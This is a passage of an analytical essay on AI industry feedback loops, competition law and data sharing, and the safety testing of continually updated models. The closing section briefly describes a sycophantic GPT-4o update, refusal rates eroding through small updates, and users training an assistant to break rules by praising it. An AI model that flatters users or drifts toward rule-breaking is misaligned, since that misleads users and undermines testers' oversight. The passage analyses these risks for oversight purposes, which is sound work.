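### What happened to Copilot

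GitHub Copilot was the product best placed to benefit from a feedback loop in programming. In November 2025 Dylan Patel told Nadella that Copilot's share of the market for AI coding tools had fallen in a year from nearly 100%, or at least well over half, to under 25%. The market's annual revenue had grown from about $500 million to between $5 billion and $6 billion. Copilot, Claude Code and Cursor each had about $1 billion in annual revenue, and OpenAI's Codex had $700 million to $800 million.

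Copilot's own revenue therefore roughly doubled. Nadella said its subscribers had risen from 20 million to 26 million in the latest quarter. He also said a smaller share of a much larger market could still be a better business, and compared this to Microsoft's move from selling server software to renting out computing power, where its share is lower but its sales are far higher. He added that Microsoft had "no birthright" to the market and would have to compete.

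Nadella's answer makes sense for Microsoft's shareholders, but it doesn't show that feedback from usage compounds a lead. In the small model, a company with well over half the use and a loop gain above 1 loses its lead only if its rivals are sufficiently better in some other way. Copilot's rivals apparently were, even though most had started with almost no users.

The case is still an imperfect test, for two reasons. Copilot began as a tool for completing lines of code, but much of the new demand was for agents that carry out whole tasks. A model probably learns little about running tests or repairing a large program from years of data on which completions people accept. GitHub also didn't control the whole feedback loop. Copilot had most of the users but offered them models from several companies. GitHub trained its own completion models on developers' feedback, but it didn't control the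 training of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

The market's growth also made Copilot's head start less valuable. If revenue is a fair guide to use, about nine-tenths of the use at the end of 2025 was new that year, and Copilot's rivals had most of it.

### Meta's reach and Meta's models

Meta is another counterexample. No AI company can reach more people with an assistant, yet Meta's Muse Wonder trails Claude Fable 5.2 by 21 points.

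That comparison is somewhat unfair to Meta, which also has a stronger model called Muse Wonder Full. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that it scored 56 on the old index in October, two points below Claude Opus 5.5 and three above GPT-6 Astra. Meta offers the model only through subscriptions to Muse Code, its programming tool. On the rebuilt index, Google's Gemini came sixth with 50, so either Muse Wonder Full scored lower or Artificial Analysis left it out.

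Meta's progress in 2026 is also hard to attribute to its user base. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026), Meta released four versions of Muse Spark in five months, and the last one ranked behind only two Claude models in September. Meta had already had billions of users for years, but its spending changed in the second half of 2025. Epoch AI describes how Meta offered researchers enormous pay packages, promised them as much computing power as any lab had, and began renting large amounts of it from other companies.

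Meta has done well in programming, where it had few users to learn from. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) compares small models with the same price per token, each in its maker's own programming tool. On a test of coding agents, Meta's Muse Ember scored 46, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 37 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 31. Outside those tools, Muse Ember beat Haiku on one programming benchmark and lost to it on another. At the least, Anthropic's much longer experience with programmers didn't give its small model a clear lead.

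The Meta case counts against the idea that a large audience is enough to put a model ahead, but none of this refutes Patel's argument about models that learn on the job. Most Instagram users aren't giving a language model difficult work, and their likes on cheerful replies don't teach it anything about a job such as accounting.

### Signs of concentration

Even so, a growing share of the industry's money and computing power is going to two companies. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

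Part of that acceleration would have happened even if no company's growth rate had changed. If one company grows fourfold a year and another tenfold, total growth speeds up as the faster company becomes a bigger part of the total. But Anthropic's growth rate did rise. According to Epoch AI, its run rate (recent revenue converted to a yearly figure) went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and press reports had it approaching $45 billion by May. Growth later slowed. In a 2026 conversation with Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel said that the revenue Anthropic added each month had levelled off, partly, he thought, because the company was putting more of its new chips into research.

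Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. The five labs with the most computing power had less than half between them. If OpenAI and Anthropic began with 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, they would have 47% after three years and more than 80% after five.

Dylan Patel expects it to happen slightly faster, with OpenAI and Anthropic controlling most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028. He says each began 2026 with about 2 gigawatts and will end it with more than 5. He expects the world to add 50 gigawatts in 2027 and about 70 in 2028, with the two companies taking 40% to 50% of the 2027 addition.

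On those figures, OpenAI and Anthropic would still have less than half of all the gigawatts, so the forecast depends on newer chips doing more per watt. If each year's chips do twice as much per watt as the last year's, the two companies would need nearly 60% of the capacity added worldwide in 2028 to end up with half of the world's computing power. That would continue the recent trend, but Dylan Patel himself isn't sure that Google, Meta and Amazon would sell them that much.

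One deal shows how chips can move toward the leaders. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent data centres from a competitor, xAI, which develops Grok. The deal covers all of Colossus 1 and part of its successor, Colossus 2. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its computing in 2025. xAI had built Colossus 1 and then found it more profitable to rent it to Anthropic.

These forecasts describe two leaders of similar size, so they don't predict that one model will pull away from the rest. They also don't depend on usage feedback, and at least two other feedback loops could produce the same concentration.

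### Revenue that buys computing power

In the revenue loop, a better model earns its maker more money, which the maker can spend on more chips to build an even better model. This loop doesn't require training on customers' conversations.

Dylan Patel measures the first step by revenue per megawatt. A megawatt of AI computing costs $10 million to $15 million a year. OpenAI earned less than the computing cost when it ran GPT-4 on older chips, but by 2026 Anthropic was earning as much as $50 million from a megawatt. That leaves a lot of money for training and research, which Patel says take about 60% of a leading lab's computing power.

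Suppose a company has 1,000 megawatts and uses 400 of them to serve customers. The table shows its annual surplus after paying for all 1,000 megawatts, but before staff and other costs.

| Revenue from each megawatt that serves customers | Price of each megawatt | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $13 million | $7 billion surplus |
| $25 million | $13 million | $3 billion shortfall |
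| $50 million | $20 million | Breaks even |
| $50 million | $25 million | $5 billion shortfall |
| $100 million | $25 million | $15 billion surplus |

At $13 million per megawatt, the company that earns $50 million per megawatt can use its surplus to rent about 540 more megawatts. A rival that earns half as much has to cut its research or find money elsewhere. A moderate difference between two models can therefore become a large difference in how much their developers can spend on the next ones.

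The table also shows that the price of computing power could weaken the loop. If the leading companies try to rent most of the world's chips, they will drive up that price. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has already charged Anthropic and Google $25 million or more per megawatt. Chipmakers and memory companies can raise their prices too, so suppliers end up with part of the leader's advantage. Dylan Patel thinks the two labs would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to get 70% of the world's computing power in 2028. He expects most computing to cost less than $20 million per megawatt at the end of 2027, because companies usually sign contracts for it long before anyone builds it.

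A company that does not release its best model, whether for safety or because a government forbids it, also earns less from each chip. Dylan Patel thinks this is one of the main things that could stop OpenAI and Anthropic from outbidding everyone else.

Rivals can pay for chips without earning much from AI. OpenAI and Anthropic spent investors' money for years before they made a profit, and Meta and Google can draw on profits from advertising. Dylan Patel considers Meta and SpaceX the only plausible candidates for third place because they are building so much computing capacity. Both companies can use that capacity for their own models or rent it out, depending on which pays better.

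The last step, from more chips to a better model, has weaker support. Dylan Patel says the leading Chinese labs, apart from ByteDance, have at most 100 to 200 megawatts each. Anthropic will have at least 25 times as much at the end of 2026, but Moonshot's best model is only about three months behind on Raschka's measure. Coordinating one training run across many data centres is hard, so Anthropic pretrained Mythos with less than 200 megawatts over about two months, although it had far more available. Dylan Patel says the difference in computing power hasn't mattered much so far, but he expects it to matter more once AI can do more of the research and models learn continually.

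If the loop works, it also runs into a limit, because once OpenAI and Anthropic have most of the world's chips, their computing power can't keep growing faster than the world's supply. Epoch AI calculates that total spending on AI infrastructure, which was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, would then have to more than double every year for their computing power to keep quadrupling.

### AI that speeds up AI research

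The research loop runs inside the company. The company's current model writes code, runs experiments and analyses results for the researchers building the next one. This loop could work without customers, as long as someone paid for the chips.

The best evidence for it comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including results for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on tasks with clear instructions, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

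METR based the estimate mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores indicated, or that Anthropic prepares its models less for benchmarks than its competitors do.

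METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other causes probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. Researchers told METR that AI couldn't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but that they had seen "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

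Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic evidently thinks that part of its advantage lies in methods rivals could copy, and that leakage would be high if it published them.

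METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for such risks in July.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI deserves credit for less than half of the speed-up. Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If AI lets them produce more ideas, their company has good reason to buy more chips for experiments as well. Tadepalli uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

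*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45,

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is the computing power available for research.

If *C* stays the same, doubling the speed of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If *C* grows in step with labour, doubling both is enough, and labour then accounts for 55% of the speed-up (on a logarithmic scale). Multiplying METR's 80% by that fraction would give AI a 44% share. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because the chips used to test ideas are separate from those used to train the final model.

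The formula also gives a rough check on METR's result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before. If coding is half of a researcher's work and the other half hasn't changed, a standard economic formula implies that effective labour rose by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Tadepalli's formula then makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, close to METR's 1.9. But Anthropic warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, so the result of this calculation should be lower than 1.8.

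If Tadepalli is right, the revenue loop and the research loop depend on each other. Revenue pays for the experiments that make AI researchers useful, and the same number of AI researchers would achieve less at a company that couldn't afford the chips.

nostalgebraist offers an explanation that needs no loop. OpenAI and Anthropic each went through one doubling of speed, about a year apart, with fairly steady progress before and after it. In 2024 nobody credited OpenAI's doubling to AI agents, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. The usual explanation is that OpenAI had begun to train reasoning models with RL on a large scale. Anthropic may simply have done the same thing later.

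This would explain why OpenAI's lead didn't last, and it gives reason to doubt that Anthropic's will. But METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist didn't, and attributed most of the *current* acceleration to AI while allowing that other factors had started it. In 2027, Anthropic should improve at a steady pace if the cause was a new method that has already had its effect, but speed up again if the cause is a strong research loop.

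### Telling the loops apart

All three loops predict that the leader will get better at programming. It is some of the most heavily used and best-paid work that models do, and it is also what AI researchers need from them. Better evidence would come from cases where the loops predict different things:

| Observation | Usage feedback | Revenue loop | Research loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader's gains are largest in heavily used tasks other than programming | Expected | Only if it spends more on those tasks | Not expected |
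| A company gets more data from users, without more revenue or chips, and improves faster | Expected | Not expected | Not expected |
| Models that a company never releases keep improving just as quickly | Not expected | Expected, if its other products bring in enough money | Expected |
| Progress speeds up before revenue and computing power do | Possible | Not expected | Possible |

Some evidence suggests that gains depend on the type of task. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in progress around the arrival of reasoning models and found none on WeirdML V2, a test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. This may be because RL training hadn't concentrated on that kind of work. But companies can buy or build practice environments for popular tasks, so improvement on those tasks needn't have come from users. A lead in skills that a model could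 have learned only from customers would be stronger evidence of feedback from usage.

It is hard to find a company that gained users without also gaining revenue or chips, since it needs chips to serve them. A change in permission to train on users' data comes closer to isolating the effect of usage feedback. In August 2025, Anthropic asked consumers to let it train on their chats and Claude Code sessions, which allowed it to learn from work its models were already doing. Its models began to improve faster a few months later, but that timing fits usage feedback and nostalgebraist's explanation equally well. Anthropic could test whether the permission made the difference by comparing its models' progress on tasks common among consumers with their progress on tasks that mostly come from business customers, whose data it had promised not to use. If it did, the models should have improved more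 on the consumer tasks.

Business customers help separate the effect of revenue from the effect of training data, because they pay but by default contribute no training data. Free users who allow training contribute data but no revenue. If a company gained a million customers of one kind and lost a million of the other, its later progress would be a good test of whether revenue or data matters more.

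Anthropic's unreleased models provide a little evidence against usage feedback as the main cause of its recent speed. Anthropic began using Mythos internally in late February 2026 and opened it to selected outside partners in early April, before the wider release in June. For about six weeks of the period that METR studied, Anthropic therefore had no customer feedback on its best model, and until June it could get feedback only from those partners. Its progress over the whole period METR studied was still about twice as fast as before. But six weeks is a short time, and customers kept using its weaker models, so their problems and corrections could have helped train the next ones. If Anthropic or OpenAI kept several generations of models in a row to itself and still pulled further ahead, usage feedback would be a much less likely explanation.

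The order of events suggests that revenue was not the original cause of Anthropic's faster progress. Its models began to improve faster in late 2025, and its revenue run rate more than tripled in the following quarter. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic's spending on computing would double in the quarter after that, from about $3 billion to $6 billion. The better models seem to have brought in the money, which is how the revenue loop is supposed to begin. A further speed-up in late 2026 or 2027, after the new chips had come into use, would be evidence that the loop worked.

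Even with good records, an evaluator may not be able to separate the effects of the feedback loops completely. Epoch AI notes that much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data. At Tencent and Shopify, AI models sort through customers' sessions and turn them into training examples. Any resulting improvement depends on the users, the AI that does researchers' work and the chips that run it, so an evaluator could reasonably credit any of the three.

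An AI company could settle much of this by training two copies of its next model with the same methods and number of chips, leaving everything learned from users out of one, and comparing the two on many kinds of work. If a company with many users and a company with few both did this, the difference between their gains would show how much having more users helped. Tencent's comparison of Echo with a conventionally trained model is a small version of this experiment, but no leading lab has published one for its main model.

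## What follows for competition rules and for releasing models

Competition authorities have to make decisions without such an experiment. So far they have acted on web search, where the evidence is better and one company has led for decades. Two orders now require Google to share search data with its rivals. Both could help AI companies, though neither gives them access to what people type into a competitor's chatbot.

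### What Google has to share

In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, largely through deals that made it the default on phones and browsers. In September 2025 Mehta ordered Google to give "qualified competitors" some data from its web index and some of its records of how people interact with search results. Google must also sell them its search results for a limited time while they build their own search engines. It doesn't have to share its advertising data.

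An AI company can qualify for the data if it meets security standards and shows that it plans to invest in competing with search engines, so the maker of a chatbot that answers questions from the web could apply. The data would help the chatbot find the right pages, but they would be of little help in writing better code or handling a customer's complaint.

Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that in July 2026 antitrust enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Google wants the court to throw out the finding, which would also end the data-sharing order. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December. They disagree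 about how to carry out the data-sharing order, and Google has told the trial court that enforcers are demanding more than the court intended.

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to "gatekeepers", large platforms that stand between businesses and consumers. Article 6(11) requires a gatekeeper with a search engine to share data on queries, rankings, clicks and views with rival search engines on fair terms, after anonymising personal data. This requirement doesn't depend on a finding that Google broke the law.

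Google has had to comply since March 2024, but hardly anyone wanted the data it offered. Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). Google's approach removed 90% to 100% of unique queries, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. In Klein and colleagues' experiment, the small search engine needed more data only for rare queries, so Google was offering its rivals mostly data on common queries, which they needed least.

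On 16 July 2026 the Commission specified what Google must offer instead:

| | Google's own programme | The Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | At least seven days, and otherwise as close to Google's own speed as is feasible |
| Longest access | Three years | Five years |
| Price | Based on the data's value | Based on what sharing costs Google |
| Chatbots | Excluded | Eligible if they offer web search |

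The decision also protects privacy differently. A search must come from a group of at least 1,000 users with the same location, device type and language, but nobody else needs to have typed the same words. Google must still remove queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as passwords and street addresses. An odd question in common words can therefore stay in the data, but a search for an obscure software library might be removed.

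To get the data, a chatbot's maker needs at least 50,000 monthly users of its search service in the EU. It also needs either two years of offering search there or, if it is a newer company, more than €50 million in investment. It can use the data to interpret queries and choose the web pages the chatbot bases its answers on, but not to train a general-purpose AI model. In the small model of the loop, the rule increases leakage in search but has little effect on leakage in language model training.

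Allcott and colleagues' estimates suggest that sharing click data would barely change Google's share of web search. The effect on chatbots could be larger, because a chatbot that already has many users can improve its answers with better search results without first persuading anyone to leave Google.

Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* points out that Google has little reason to make the data it shares useful. At a price based on cost, Google earns almost nothing from sharing and helps its competitors, so it gains more from delaying or degrading the data. Companies that license patents, by contrast, usually want more customers, so regulators worry that they will charge too much. The commentary also objects that the requirements for new companies could exclude technically excellent ones that have raised too little money.

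Google must start sharing search data in January 2027 unless a court intervenes. It appealed in September, saying the order would force it to share people's private searches without enough anonymisation (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google appeals against EU order to share data*). Google also asked the EU's General Court to suspend the order during the appeal, according to *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026), from The News International. The Commission maintains that its safeguards protect users.

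### Whether to act before a market tips

People who want regulators to act early worry that a remedy will arrive after the market has tipped. The US government sued Google in October 2020, and more than six years later the appeal is undecided. Under the DMA, rivals will have waited almost three years from the start of Google's obligation for the first data they are likely to want. GitHub Copilot, by comparison, lost most of its share of the AI coding tool market in about one year. A court would be too slow to stop a runaway leader in AI, but Copilot's rivals caught up without a court's help, which weakens the case for acting early.

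The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) supports sharing search data to overcome barriers created by scale and network effects, and recommends that other governments adopt the Commission's approach. Prüfer and Schottmüller also find that sharing user data can keep a market from tipping.

A delay matters more when the loop gain is higher. Suppose a leader starts with 60% of the use and a gain of 1.2, and a sharing rule would create leakage of 0.4. If regulators wait five rounds, the leader's share reaches 73%. The rule then cuts the gain to 0.72, and three rounds later the leader is down to 59%. If the gain is 1.5 instead, the leader has 96% after five rounds, and the same rule cuts the gain only to 0.9. Five rounds after that, the leader still has 86%.

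Even then the lead is shrinking, so the data alone don't make it irreversible. But the rival with 4% of the market could run out of money or, as in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, stop investing because it expects to lose. This danger is smaller for Google and Meta, which have advertising profits, than for a start-up.

The first argument against early action is that data aren't much of an obstacle for newcomers. Abbott and Marar, who work at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, write in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* that newcomers can collect data from the web, license them, buy them from brokers or generate them. They argue that having the right data matters more than having a lot, and that better algorithms have usually beaten bigger databases. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a commanding lead in September 2023, but by November 2024, 17 labs had produced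 models that beat it.

They also set a high standard for calling something a barrier to entry. Every business has start-up costs, and they would call such a cost a barrier only if it keeps out competitors in a way that leaves consumers worse off than the proposed remedy would. Geoffrey Manne and Dirk Auer of the International Center for Law and Economics, whom they quote, make a related objection. Companies use data to improve their products or lower their prices. If that counts as a barrier, then so does any improvement an incumbent makes, and companies would be faulted simply for competing.

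The 17 labs are good evidence that followers can reach a level the leader has already reached, but not that they can catch a leader that keeps improving. The lag of open-weight models is a better measure of that. A newcomer can buy legal documents or hire programmers to write test problems, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no reason to sell it the data most important to this argument, the sessions in which customers corrected their models.

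ChatGPT's popularity is better evidence for Abbott and Marar's argument. They report that ChatGPT had 61.3% of chatbot use in December 2025, more than four times Gemini's share, but that this didn't keep OpenAI ahead of Anthropic.

If problems appear, Abbott and Marar want regulators to rely on existing US antitrust law, which they consider flexible enough to deal with companies that use data to exclude rivals. That law would work against a company that paid customers not to share their sessions with anyone else. But a company could gain a compounding lead without excluding anyone, just by building the best model, attracting the most difficult work and learning from it with its customers' permission. US law doesn't forbid a monopoly won that way. Google makes the same point in its appeal, quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026), arguing that "competition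 on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". Someone who fears this kind of lead therefore needs a rule like the DMA, which applies to large platforms whether or not they have done anything wrong.

### How forced sharing can hurt customers

A company that is behind has a reason to treat customers well, because it needs their data. In Hagiu and Wright's model, a newcomer with a lot left to learn will accept losses to win customers. A rule requiring the leader to share its data weakens this incentive, because the newcomer can let the leader pay to attract the customers who produce it.

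Hagiu and Wright conclude that requiring a market leader to share data from its users could leave customers better or worse off overall. Suppose a small company accepts a loss of $10 a month on each subscriber to its coding assistant because it learns from their corrections. A new law then lets it buy the corrections made by the leader's users for a small fee. It now needs to subsidise fewer subscribers, so it raises its price, and the leader can then raise its own. Customers lose at first, but they gain later as the shared data improve the small company's assistant and put more pressure on the leader.

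The early loss from a sharing rule should be small where followers have stopped competing hard for users, as is probably the case in web search, because there are few discounts left to lose. The loss should be larger in AI, where several companies are spending heavily to win customers. This is a problem for people who want to act early, because a sharing rule harms competition most while the market is still open.

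The Commission's decision limits free-riding to some extent. A company must attract 50,000 users before it gets any data, and its access ends after five years. The Commission expects the time limit and the seven-day delay to encourage recipients to develop their own technology.

Hagiu and Wright have a similar worry about privacy rules. If a law makes it easier for people to keep their data from every company, a leader that has already learned most of what it needs will lose little, but a follower that still has to learn from each new customer will fall further behind. A rule that required opt-in consent for training on chats could therefore protect companies that had already trained on millions of them. Such a rule may still be right despite this drawback, since people may care more about privacy than about competition between AI companies.

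A sharing rule for chatbot conversations would also be much harder to write than one for search. Under the Commission's decision, Google must remove long queries and can link at most three searches by the same person. Programming requests are often very long, and a user's correction makes sense only alongside the answer it corrects. Applying the same privacy rules to coding sessions would therefore remove most of what a competitor could learn from, but relaxing them would give competitors access to companies' private code.

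Making it easier for users to switch assistants may be more practical. A right to take their saved history with them would do this without giving any company the data of people who don't use its assistant.

### What it costs to hold a model back

If a model improves through use, a company that delays a release for safety testing loses improvement as well as revenue. Suppose its models improve by one point a month through in-house research and by another point a month through use. If it tests for three extra months, it loses three points, which a competitor that skips the tests gains. If in-house research instead adds two points a month and use only 0.2, the company loses just 0.6 of a point over the same delay, so it can take the time to test.

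These sums apply only if the company has no other model in use. If customers keep using its older models during the delay, the company misses only the feedback on the new model's mistakes and on work that customers wouldn't have trusted an older model to do.

A strong feedback loop gives companies a reason to release models early and widely but keep the weights closed. If the weights are open, a competitor can build on the model and keep the feedback from usage, as Cursor did with Moonshot's Kimi.

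A company that improves its models mainly through AI-assisted research loses little feedback by keeping its best model private, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The main cost is lost revenue, and competitors can't copy or rent the model while it stays private.

Both situations pose safety risks. If progress comes mainly from usage, companies will be tempted to test too little before release. If it comes mainly from research, companies may use their most capable models internally for months, where outsiders can't examine them. Early release at least lets independent researchers find problems while models are weaker. Regulators who require strict tests before release but none before internal use could give companies another reason to keep their models internal.

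A limited release to selected partners, like the one Anthropic gave Mythos, can recover some of the lost learning if the partners let the company train on their sessions. Governments could also require the same minimum testing period from every developer. Each would still lose time, but none would fall behind its competitors by being careful, as long as the rule covered every serious developer. A data-sharing rule would also reduce the pressure to release early, because a company that delayed its model could learn from its competitors' users while it waited.

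### Testing a model that keeps changing

Safety testing traditionally happens before a release and covers one fixed set of weights. A model updated on Cursor's five-hour cycle could go through about 1,750 versions in a year. If expert testers need two weeks to examine one version, 67 newer ones could appear before they finish. Cursor's automatic tests can keep up with this pace, but OpenAI's automatic tests missed the problem that some expert testers sensed in the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

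Small changes can also add up without any single one failing a test. Suppose a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests, and each update lowers that rate by 0.1 percentage points. On a test with 1,000 such requests, each update would add one failure, too few to distinguish from chance. After 100 updates, or about three weeks, the model would refuse only 85%. The developer can guard against this by comparing each version with the last one that experts examined, as well as with its immediate predecessor.

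Some failures take weeks to appear, as in one of Kongsilp's experiments, so a test before release would miss them. Users can also change a model on purpose. A group that praised an assistant whenever it broke a rule could teach it to break more rules, and this training would begin after the developer had finished testing the original model.

The problem would be worse if each customer had its own copy of the model. A company with 10,000 business customers might then have 10,000 different models to test, each shaped by private work that outside testers aren't allowed to see.

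Medical regulators have faced a milder version of this problem. The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of an AI-based device submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. Once the agency approves the plan, the maker can update the device within those limits without applying again. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that keep learning. If the provider specified a change in advance and the original assessment covered it, the change doesn't trigger a new assessment.

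A plan that lists in advance what a model will learn suits a program that looks for tumours in scans, because its maker can say what that will be. It suits a general-purpose model less well, because the attraction of continual learning is that the model might pick up skills nobody planned.

Another approach is to limit how much a model may change before it needs a full examination. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, called for a new assessment after a large enough jump in capability or after six months' worth of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. A model updated every five hours would go through nearly 900 versions in six months, so a calendar alone would be a poor trigger. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI instead has developers choose several kinds of trigger for lighter tests between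 full assessments, including time, computing power and changes in who can use the model. Developers must also monitor models after release.

Developers also need to be able to restore an earlier version of a model. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update quickly because it still had the earlier version. If a model had learned from a billion sessions since its last good version, the developer would have to discard what it learned from all of them, or retrain on the sessions the developer still trusted. A company whose lead depended on those sessions would be reluctant to do either.

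Storing new lessons outside the weights would make this easier. If a model saves what it learns as written rules, as Tablan and colleagues' did, a person can read a rule, test it and delete it without affecting the others. The weights stay the same, so earlier tests of them still apply, although someone has to check that the model behaves well with the new rules. The model may learn less this way than it would if its weights were changed.
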